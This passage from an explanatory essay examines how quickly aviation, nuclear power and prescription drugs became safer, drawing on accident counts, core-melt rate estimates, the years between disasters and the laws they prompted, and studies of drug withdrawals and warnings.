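Starting in 1959 makes sense for estimating how long a new kind of aircraft takes to become safe. But jets already had airports, weather forecasts, air traffic control and trained pilots from fifty years of propeller flying, so 57 years is too low an estimate for a technology that starts with none of these.

### The accidents of 2025 and 2026

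ICAO counted four fatal airline accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, and the rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, or from 65 to 78 per billion passengers. ICAO called the fall in fatal accidents a significant achievement, but if the two years had been equally dangerous, chance alone would produce a fall at least this large about 9% of the time.

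One crash accounted for two-thirds of the deaths. An Air India Boeing 787 lost power after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, and 260 people died, including 19 on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. Boeing's 2026 edition leaves out the crash, so it still lists no hull losses for the 787.

Two American accidents stand out in 2026, and Uno TV's *Accidentes aéreos en EE.UU* (2026) describes both. On 22 March a regional jet hit a fire engine while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport, killing both pilots. On 6 September a Boeing 767 carrying cargo for Amazon ran off the end of a runway in Miami and killed five people on the ground. No passengers died in either accident, so Barnett's measure and Hayes's count would exclude both.

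### How long the fixes took

Several of aviation's most important safety measures followed particular accidents, but they were generally adopted anywhere from one year to almost fifty years after the accident.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them without knowing what had gone wrong, and resumed flights in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until the cabin burst. The cause was metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow each time the load changes.

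American regulators responded in 1956 by accepting "fail-safe" designs, which survive the failure of a single part. In 1978, 22 years later, they began requiring manufacturers to assume that cracks exist and to show that inspectors would find them in time. An Aloaha Airlines 737 still lost much of its cabin roof in flight in 1988 because many small cracks had joined up. American regulators issued a rule on that kind of damage in 2010.

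Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, and all 128 people on board died. Both crews were flying outside controlled airspace and had to see and avoid each other. About two years later, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration, to run a single system of air traffic control. Engineers also worked on devices to warn pilots of a coming collision, but early versions gave too many false alarms. Congress required them on large airliners only after another collision, over Cerritos in California in 1986, and American airlines had fitted them by the end of 1993. Most of the world's large airliners had to carry them from 2003, 47 years after the Grand Canyon collision.

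Collision-avoidance systems do not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are close to the ground, because a wrong instruction there could be as dangerous as the other aircraft. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided at low altitude near Washington, and 67 people died.

Ground proximity warnings spread much faster. In December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Some airlines had already begun to buy a device that could warn pilots that they were too close to the ground, and American regulators made it compulsory on large airliners within about a year. The crash also led to a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, through which pilots can voluntarily report near misses.

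The deadliest accident in aviation history happened at Tenerife in March 1977. A KLM captain began his take-off in fog without clearance, and his plane hit a Pan Am jumbo jet on the runway, killing 583 people. His flight engineer had asked whether the other aircraft was out of the way, but the captain dismissed the question. NASA held a workshop in 1979 on how crews work together, and United Airlines began training its crews in 1981 to question their captains and share decisions. American regulators made this training compulsory for airline pilots in 1998.

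| Accident | Change | General adoption | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Designs that survive the failure of one part | 1956 (American rules) | 2 |
| Comet, 1954 | Designs that allow for hidden cracks | 1978 (American rules) | 24 |
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | Federal air traffic control agency | 1958 | 2 |
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | Collision warnings in the cockpit | 1993 (US), 2003 (worldwide) | 37 to 47 |
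| TWA near Washington, 1974 | Ground proximity warnings | 1975 (US) | 1 |
| Tenerife, 1977 | Training crews to work together | 1998 (US) | 21 |

Changes came quickly when a solution already existed or Congress could simply create an agency. Collision warnings took so long partly because engineers had to invent a system that pilots would trust. Crew training needed no new technology, but changing how captains behaved took two decades. The years in the table also mix the effects of several accidents, since the Cerritos accident did as much as the Grand Canyon one to bring in collision warnings.

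The 737 MAX shows that even a fast modern investigation can be too slow to prevent a second crash. In October 2018 one crashed off Indonesia after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. Boeing and the American regulator told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the American regulator cleared a modified version in November 2020. Airlines had kept flying the MAX before the cause was fixed, just as they had resumed flying the Comet.

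Fixes also depend on someone finding out what went wrong and publishing it. IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the accident reports that international rules required for 2019–2023. In Africa, which had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025, the figure was 19%.

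## Nuclear power: learning from very few accidents

In 1954 a small reactor at Obninsk in the Soviet Union became the first to supply a public electricity grid. Power reactors have had three large accidents since then: at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Statisticians can track the safety of jets through 645 fatal accidents, but reactors have had only three to ten core melts, depending on the definition. If the count is three, one more accident raises the estimated risk by a third.

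### Estimating the risk before an accident

In the 1960s engineers had almost no accidents to count, so they calculated the risk of a core melt from the probabilities that individual parts would fail. In this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and work out what else would have to fail for the fuel to melt. They estimate the probability of each failure, multiply the probabilities along each chain of failures, and add up the results.

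Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate subsystems gives a very small chance that all of them fail, but the result holds only if they fail independently. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites a 1966 calculation in which General Electric gave each of three major subsystems a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and concluded that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic failure. At the Fukushima plant, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 of them would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

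The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large fault analysis, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. It estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which gives a country with 100 reactors a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The study's upper bound was much higher, about one in 3,300 reactor-years (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012, *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*). In 1978, after a critical review, the Commission announced that it did not consider the study's overall risk figures reliable.

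Regulators and companies kept using the method, and most of the later estimates were lower. An analysis of five American plants in 1990 gave an average of 1 in 11,000, and by 2008 an industry research institute put the American figure at 1 in 50,000. Manufacturers claim far less risk for new designs. Raju quotes 1 in 1.4 million for the French company Areva's EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000.

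### Counting the core melts

The other way to estimate the risk is to divide the number of core melts by the reactor-years. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or one per 3,700 reactor-years. With so few accidents, the 95% interval is wide, from one per 1,442 to one per 13,548. Its best estimate is more than five times the 1975 figure.

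Their four accidents are the three large ones and a partial melt in 1967 at Chapelcross in Scotland. They left out experimental reactors and the military reactor that caught fire at Windscale in England in 1957. They also left out three accidents that others include, because neither of their source lists recorded them as core melts. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one was at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989.

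Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, think that only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima should count. At Saint-Laurent, 50 kilograms of more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted in 1969, and the fuel in one of more than a thousand channels melted in 1980. They say that fuel at Greifswald overheated but did not melt, whereas Raju calls that accident a partial meltdown. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque include all of these accidents, along with those at Chapelcross and three experimental or demonstration reactors in the United States.

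Analysts also disagree about whether Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, was one accident or three. Rose and Sweeting count one because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju counts three because each reactor contributed its own reactor-years to the total. Both are reasonable, since one is the right count for predicting how often nuclear disasters will happen worldwide and three is right for estimating the chance that a given reactor will melt down.

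All these counts stop at 2012 or earlier, except for the database by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues. According to the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the world had accumulated 20,551 reactor-years by January 2026. With the 417 reactors that the IAEA listed as operating in July, the total by early October was about 20,900. No power reactor has had a core melt since Fukushima, so the updated rates are lower:

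| Accidents included | Count | Core melts per reactor-year, to October 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 34,000 |
| The same, plus Chapelcross | 4 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 19,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 13,000 |
| The three large accidents, Saint-Laurent (twice), Greifswald | 6 | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 9,500 |
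| The same, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 6,100 |
| All of these, plus Chapelcross and three experimental reactors, with Fukushima as one | 10 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 4,400 |

The choice of list changes the answer more than threefold. The formula assumes that accidents are independent, so the intervals are too narrow in the rows that count Fukushima as three accidents.

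The international guideline for existing reactors is less than one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. None of the best estimates in the table meets it, though the first three intervals include it. There have been no core melts since Fukushima, but the period since then amounts to only about 6,100 reactor-years, which by the rule of three shows that the rate is below about 1 in 2,000. Even if the rate were Rose and Sweeting's average of 1 in 3,700, there would have been a 19% chance of no melts in that time. With about as many reactors as today, it would take until the 2080s without a core melt for the record since 2011 to show that the guideline had been met. So any evidence that nuclear power has reached mature safety has to come mostly from fault analysis.

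### Whether the record refutes the fault analyses

The 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies about one core melt in 20,900 reactor-years. If the estimate is right, there was a 9% chance of at least three core melts, so it could still be right if we count only the three large accidents. Adding Chapelcross lowers the chance to 2%, and counting all ten accidents lowers it to less than one in a million. Our judgment of the study therefore depends on whether it was meant to predict accidents that melted only a few fuel channels or happened in experimental reactors.

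The Reactor Safety Study was also about American plants. By the end of 2011 these had run for 3,731 reactor-years and had one core melt, at Three Mile Island. If the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of at least one in that time was 17%. The worldwide counts include Soviet and British designs that the study's engineers never analysed, so a high worldwide rate is weak evidence that their estimate for American plants was wrong.

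*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports a more general reply from specialists in fault analysis, who say it is a mistake to treat the results of many analyses as the total risk, because those analyses cover only normal operation or only accidents that begin inside the plant. In the database by Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 26% of the events that mattered for the safety of the core happened while the reactor was shut down or changing power, and 13% began with something external, such as a flood or a failure of the power lines.

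This reply does not apply to Westinghouse, whose estimate of 1 in 2 million includes floods, earthquakes and extreme winds. At Areva's claimed rate, we would expect 0.01 core-damage accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012, but there were six, or eight with Fukushima counted as three. Given this record, Raju calculated a probability of about 3 in a billion billion that the true rate was as low as Areva claimed. When he allowed for steady improvement with experience, the probability rose to about 1 in 100 billion.

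Raju's argument is a convincing criticism of the idea that existing reactors are this safe, but it is less convincing for new designs. He assumed that reactors had become at most 50 times safer since the early days. Getting from the observed average of about 1 in 2,500 to Areva's figure would take an improvement of more than 500 times, so his assumption largely rules out that figure from the start. A new design could be 500 times safer than the average old one, but nobody could show this from operation, since that would take more than 4 million reactor-years without a core melt.

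Fault analysis is better at finding a plant's weak points than at estimating its total risk. Analysts can use it to identify which pump or cable contributes most to the danger, even if their estimate of the total is ten times too low. But they cannot prove that they have thought of every way an accident could start. Between 2000 and 2010, 30% of the significant near misses at American plants followed sequences of events that the plants' own fault analyses had left out.

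### Whether reactors became safer with experience

Vaurio's *Learning from Nuclear Accident Experience* (1984) gives the most optimistic of the estimates from accident counts. Vaurio fitted learning curves to core-damage accidents in electricity-producing plants, of which his conference paper counts nine, and estimated that the rate had fallen from one per 25 reactor-years to one per 2,500. In his model, the chance that a plant had a serious flaw fell from 0.1 to 0.01, and the rest of the hundredfold fall in the accident rate came partly from the growing number of plants.

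His final rate of 1 in 2,500 reactor-years has held up fairly well. Reactors have run for about 17,700 reactor-years since 1984, so that rate would predict about seven core-damage accidents. Even by the broadest definition there have been three, or five if Fukushima is counted as three. The rate has probably fallen somewhat since he wrote.

Most of the early improvement came from leaving the experimental stage. Of the ten accidents on Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list, five happened by 1969, when the world had only 391 reactor-years of experience. That is one accident per 78 reactor-years, compared with about one per 4,100 since, a rate about 50 times lower. Three of the five early accidents were in experimental reactors. Without them, the rate fell by a factor of about 20, and the early rate rests on two small melts.

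It is hard to show any improvement from the three large accidents alone. Interpolating between Raju's totals gives about 3,800 reactor-years worldwide by the time of Chernobyl. Two of the three accidents happened in that period and one in the 17,100 reactor-years since, so the rate seems to have fallen ninefold. But if the risk per reactor-year had never changed, there would still be a 9% chance of at least two of the three accidents happening that early.

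Researchers have therefore looked for learning in less serious events, which are more common. Rose and Sweeting used one list from the Guardian newspaper and another by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Their chapter gives the Guardian's list as 24 events in one place and 35 in another, and Sovacool's as 99 both before and after they removed five. The rates they report fit the 16 events they say remained from the Guardian's list, and the 94 from Sovacool's that their table of countries adds up to.

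In Sovacool's data, the rate fell from 0.010 events per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. That is about 2% a year, compared with 7% a year for the risk of dying on a flight. Over the same period, the world's operating experience grew about 150-fold. In the Guardian's data, the rate stayed near 0.001 after the first few years, and Rose and Sweeting found no evidence of learning.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because sixteen events are too few to show a 2.5-fold fall, and the pace of learning in Sovacool's list is well within the margin of error for the Guardian's list. Sovacool's list may not be a fair sample, however. It contains 54 events at American plants, but the rate in the rest of the world would predict about 15. Either American plants had far more accidents or Americans recorded far more of them, and Rose and Sweeting could not tell which. They also noticed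 that core melts were suspiciously common relative to the listed events, only about 4 to 15 times rarer by their rates. Plants have many more minor failures than that ratio implies. The American regulator received more than 6,600 reports of them between 1990 and 1992.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette expanded the list to 174 events and analysed those that cost at least $20 million in 2013 prices. The rate of these events per reactor-year fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl, and then levelled off. They estimated it at 0.002 to 0.003 in 2015 and expected it to stay there. They found no decline when they fitted trends that began after Chernobyl.

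The world had about 5,000 reactor-years of experience in 1989 and has more than four times as many now. If reactors became safer mainly through use, the rate should have kept falling, so a plateau would be evidence against that explanation. But there is too little data to rule out a continued fall. At the pace Rose and Sweeting found, the rate would have fallen by about 45% between 1990 and 2014. There were fewer than 40 events of this size in those years, so a fall of 45% would be hard to distinguish from none.

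Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette also found that the median cost of an event fell from $283 million to $77 million after Three Mile Island, but the largest events became much worse. Fukushima accounts for about 60% of the total cost of the 174 events they studied. Making small accidents rarer and cheaper therefore doesn't guarantee fewer disasters.

### How much one accident should change the estimate

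Escobar Rangel and Lévêque state in their abstract that Fukushima raised the risk of a core melt in the following year by a factor of ten. None of their four calculations gives ten. All four use the same list of ten accidents:

| Method | Core melts per reactor-year before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, starting from a fault analysis | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | up 8% |
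| Rate that changes steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times higher |
| Recent years count most | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 44 times higher |

They prefer the last method because reactors have improved, so old accidents are weaker evidence about the present. The weight of each year's data shrinks by about a fifth every year, so a ten-year-old accident has about an eighth of its original weight. By 2010 the last core melt on the list was 21 years old and counted for almost nothing, so one new accident then dominated the estimate.

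The resulting rate of 1 in 510 would mean nearly one core melt a year among the world's 430 or so reactors, but none has happened in the fifteen years since Fukushima. The method would also have lowered its estimate with every year without a melt, but an estimate that swings this much is weak evidence of how safe reactors are. The constant rate has the opposite problem, because it treats a reactor from 1960 and one from 2010 as equally dangerous. The estimates made after Fukushima differ 60-fold even though they are based on the same accidents, so most of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how quickly reactors improve.

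### What changed after the accidents

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. About half of the core melted, but little radiation got out. Afterwards companies trained crews on full-scale simulators of their own control rooms, wrote new emergency instructions, and analysed possible faults at each plant separately. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate that safety upgrades after the accident cost $100–200 billion worldwide, more than ten times the damage it did.

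The Chernobyl reactor could surge in power as its cooling water boiled away, and it exploded during a test. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, at an estimated cost of $2–8 billion. The accident also led operators around the world to form an association in 1989 to share information. It now collects several thousand reports a year, which only its members can read. In 1990 the IAEA introduced a public scale that rates the severity of nuclear events from 0 to 7.

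The tsunami cut off Fukushima's power supply, leaving the plant unable to cool its fuel. Regulators and manufacturers have since pushed for reactors that can stay cool for long periods without mains or generator power. Japan shut down all its reactors, and the upgrades cost an estimated $60–120 billion.

Most of this work means modifying old plants, because reactors last even longer than airliners. In July 2026, 207 of the world's 417 operating reactors were at least 40 years old, so they started up around the time of the Chernobyl accident or earlier.

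A serious near miss can lead to changes on the same scale. In 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a seal. The fire burned for seven hours and disabled safety systems on two reactors. Neither core melted, but American plants spent an estimated $7–12 billion, in nominal dollars, on modifications.

### Near misses as an earlier measure

Each of the three large accidents had a forerunner that could have warned the industry:

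| Forerunner | What happened | Later accident | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, Ohio, 1977 | A relief valve stuck open | Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2 |
| Leningrad, 1975 | Fuel was damaged in a reactor of the Chernobyl type | Chernobyl, 1986 | 11 |
| Blayais, France, 1999 | High tide and wind flooded part of the site and cut power | Fukushima, 2011 | 12 |

France tightened its flooding rules after Blayais. Japan also had warnings, but according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, both the operator and the regulator ignored evidence from the 1980s that waves higher than 10 metres had struck the Fukushima area.

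Near misses can also show improvement long before core melts do. American regulators estimate the probability that each serious failure would have led to core damage. Suppose reactors had 100 such failures in 2,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. We would expect 0.1 core-damage accidents, or 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. If reactors had only 50 such failures in the next 2,000 reactor-years, we could be fairly confident that safety had improved, even though no core had melted in either period. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues report that this kind of analysis, applied to their own database of about 900 events, showed that the rate of core damage fell over time.

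The method still has to take its probabilities from fault analysis, so it can miss the same things. But it starts from failures that really happened, including those nobody had predicted.

It also requires people to report near misses and rate them by how close they came to an accident. The public severity scale rates a near miss at most 3, however narrow the escape. In 2011 the tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 10 kilometres away. Only one power line survived there, but the crew kept the reactors cool. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues calculate that a scale based on risk would rate such a case 6 if the chance of a major accident was above 10%. Only the United States has published estimates of this kind for its own near misses.

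## Medicines: finding the harm before sale

The procedure for testing drugs before sale and monitoring them afterwards has matured. But medicines have no single accident rate that falls with experience, as jets do, because each new drug is a different chemical that may do harm in a new way. A company that withdraws a harmful drug therefore often learns little about its next one, whereas an airline that trains its crews better makes all its later flights safer.

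It is hard to measure how well that procedure works. Nobody knows how many patients drugs harm each year, and *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (2006) warns that withdrawals are a poor substitute because they are rare and can happen for reasons other than danger. Better surveillance also finds more harm, which can make drugs look more dangerous than before. Researchers mostly measure how long a harm goes unnoticed and what share of new drugs turn out to have a serious harm that was not on the label.

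### Three disasters and the laws that followed

The first American drug law, in 1906, penalised false labels but did not require anyone to test a drug. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors already used safely as a tablet against infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association received reports of deaths. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) reports 105 deaths in total.

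Almost all of the 239 field inspectors and chemists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) searched for the bottles, and with local officials they recovered 234 of the 240 gallons (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The FDA could seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the sale would have been legal. Medical journals had already published evidence that the solvent damaged kidneys.

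President Roosevelt signed a new drug law in June 1938, about nine months after the first shipments. The bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's online history. Companies now had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but the law did not specify which tests they had to do. The FDA also notes that an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

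The German company Chemie Grünenthal put thalidomide on sale as a sedative in 1957, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, but it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*). The first known case dates from 1956, before the drug went on general sale, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Doctors in Germany and Australia independently identified the cause in 1961.

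Congress amended the law in October 1962, and once again a bill was already pending. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, but won support for reform only after the thalidomide disaster. Under the amendments, a company could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to show in controlled trials that the drug worked, and to report any harm it did after sale.

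Other governments began to collect reports of side effects. From 1964, Britain asked doctors to send in a yellow card for each suspected case. In 1968, the World Health Organization began pooling national reports from ten countries. These schemes are good at detecting drugs that cause unusual illnesses but poor at detecting drugs that cause common ones, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

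The harm from Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was established only after the FDA approved it in 1999. In a trial published in 2000, 0.4% of patients who took it had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not settle the matter because it had no placebo group. A later trial with a placebo group found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on rofecoxib, mainly after 18 months of use, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress let the FDA order further studies and label changes after approval, and told it to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for signs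 of harm.

| Drug | On sale | Doctors recognise the harm | New American law | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | September 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 | 105 deaths |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | October 1962 | More than 10,000 children |
| Rofecoxib | 1999 | 2000 (disputed), 2004 (accepted) | September 2007 | 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart cases (estimate) |

Congress acted within about three years of each discovery. The delays differed mainly in how long the harm went unrecognised, which depended on how noticeable it was. The elixir caused kidney failure within days or weeks. Thalidomide's damage appeared months after the mother took the pill, but babies are so rarely born with missing limbs that doctors noticed the clusters. Heart attacks are common, so a drug that doubles the risk can harm far more people before anyone is sure.

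### What trials can and cannot detect

Companies now test a drug on animals and then on people in three phases. The last column of this table uses the rule of three to show how common a side effect must be to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The patient numbers are typical ranges.

| Stage | People | Main question | Side effects likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, mostly healthy | What doses can people tolerate? | 1 in 7 to 1 in 33 |
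| Phase 2 | 100 to 300 patients | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | 1 in 33 to 1 in 100 |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work better than a placebo or an older drug? | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| After sale | Often millions | What did the trials miss? | Far rarer ones, if doctors report them |

The column is optimistic, since some people in each trial usually take a placebo. It also assumes that patients who don't take the drug never get the same illness. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients would have a heart attack each year anyway and that a drug doubles the risk. In a six-month trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, we would expect 10 heart attacks in the drug group and 5 in the placebo group. A trial of that size has about a one in five chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If two million people then took the drug for a year, it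 would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks.

Real trials are often no bigger than this one. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Rofecoxib's danger became clear only after 18 months.

The people in trials also differ from those who later take the drug. Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, give the example of cisapride, which the FDA approved for night-time heartburn in adults. Paediatricians prescribed it to babies, and 24 reportedly died. Sometimes the trials did find the problem. Some patients in trials of the bowel drug alosetron developed inflammation of the colon from poor blood flow. The FDA still approved the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew it within a year because of this side effect.

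### Whether time or procedure kept thalidomide out of the United States

The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had been in her job for a month. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Kelsey thought the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and she used the 60-day rule to reject the application four times. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who took the drug. She suspected that Merrell had known of this, and asked the company to prove that the drug did not harm unborn babies. Merrell proposed a warning label instead. It withdrew its application after doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to birth defects.

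The FDA identified 17 American thalidomide cases, compared with more than 2,500 in Germany, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). If the first application had taken effect after 60 days, American women could have bought the drug for about a year before doctors recognised the danger. About 4.4 times as many babies were born in the United States as in West Germany at the time. If half the German cases came from the final year of sales, and American women had taken the drug at the same rate, that year would have harmed about 5,500 American babies (0.5 × 2,500 × 4.4). These assumptions are crude, but the true figure would probably have been in the thousands.

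Thalidomide was on sale in Germany for four years, so time alone did not protect people. The American procedure might not have found the harm either. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that even the stricter 1962 rules would have let thalidomide through. The strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage was not in common use, and an ordinary set of trials might have included too few newborns to show it. Vargesson confirms that mice are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys.

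Kennedy and Edwards are probably right that an ordinary trial would have missed thalidomide's harm, but a small study of women who took it in early pregnancy would very likely have found it. Thalidomide does its damage between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, and the lowest estimates of the risk to a baby exposed in that period are about 20%. At that rate, 14 such pregnancies would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one damaged baby (1 − 0.8^14), but nobody was studying them. After 1962, regulators began to require tests on several animal species, including tests for harm to the foetus.

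An FDA procedure protected Americans by keeping thalidomide off the market while doctors in other countries discovered the harm in children there. If all governments had held the drug back as the FDA did, they would have learned nothing from the delay.

The procedure also had a gap that let Merrell hand out the drug for "investigational" use. The company sent pills to 1,267 doctors, who gave them to patients with little supervision, and ten of the FDA's 17 cases came from these pills. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, by a survivors' group, reports that Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million doses this way, about as many as West Germans took in two and a half days. The official count may be too low, since survivors estimate that there are about 100 of them, according to a review quoted by the publisher of Vanderbes's *Wonder Drug*.

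### What still gets through

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of side effects, identified from regulators' records, reference books and medical journals. Deaths were among the reasons for a quarter of the withdrawals. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch to a published report of the side effect was four years, and the median time from that report to the first withdrawal was three years. The slowest quarter took at least eight years from report to withdrawal.

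Onakpoya and colleagues found that first reports of harm now come sooner after launch, but that the time from report to withdrawal has not consistently shortened. The first finding needs caution because the search ended in 2014. A drug launched in 2005 could appear on the list only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, which makes recent delays look short.

Decisions to withdraw drugs usually rested on weak evidence. In 71% of cases, the best evidence was reports about individual patients, though this fell to 35% for drugs launched since 2000. Countries also reached different decisions. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. African countries withdrew the fewest, so patients there probably kept taking drugs that other countries had judged too dangerous.

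Some drugs found to be harmful stay on sale with a "boxed warning", the strongest kind on an American drug label. Lasser and colleagues compared 26 annual editions of the standard reference book for doctors and found that 56 of the 548 drugs approved in 1975–1999, or 10%, had either gained such a warning or been withdrawn. They estimated that the share would reach 20% after 25 years on sale, since problems with the newer drugs had not yet had time to emerge. Half of the withdrawals happened within two years of launch, but half of all warnings and withdrawals together took more than seven.

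Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2001–2010 and found that, by February 2017, 32% had had a safety problem after approval, at a median of 4.2 years (HealthDay, *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*, 2017). Their share is higher than Lasser's partly because they also counted FDA safety announcements. Only three of the drugs were withdrawn.

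Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After the US Food and Drug*, tested whether the 2007 law had made a difference, using similar criteria on 560 drugs approved in 2001–2019. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of the drugs approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those approved after it. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.47 to 1.02. Among the drugs it acted on within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

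| Study | Drugs | What counts as a problem | Share with a problem | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, approved 1975–1999 | Withdrawal or new boxed warning | 10% by 2000, 20% expected over 25 years | 2.9% |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | The same, or an FDA safety announcement | 32% | 1.4% |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560, approved 2001–2019 | The same, or an FDA safety announcement | 23% | 1.4% |

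Doernberg and colleagues cautioned that their study could not show cause and effect, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. The comparison probably understates any effect of the law, because the FDA could also use its new powers on drugs approved before the law. For example, a drug approved in 2006 spent most of its first five years under the new rules.

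Fewer drugs now leave the market, but new drugs haven't necessarily become twice as safe. The FDA may prefer to add a warning, and problems with newer drugs have had less time to emerge. The clearest improvement is in speed, which matters because companies can sell a new drug to many people quickly. Lasser and colleagues note that nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of five drugs withdrawn in one year, 1997–1998, and that three of the five had been on sale for less than two years.

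### The cost of waiting

Critics of strict testing point out that delaying a good drug also kills people. Those people rarely know that the drug would have saved them, while people harmed by a bad drug can blame the regulator who approved it, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious.

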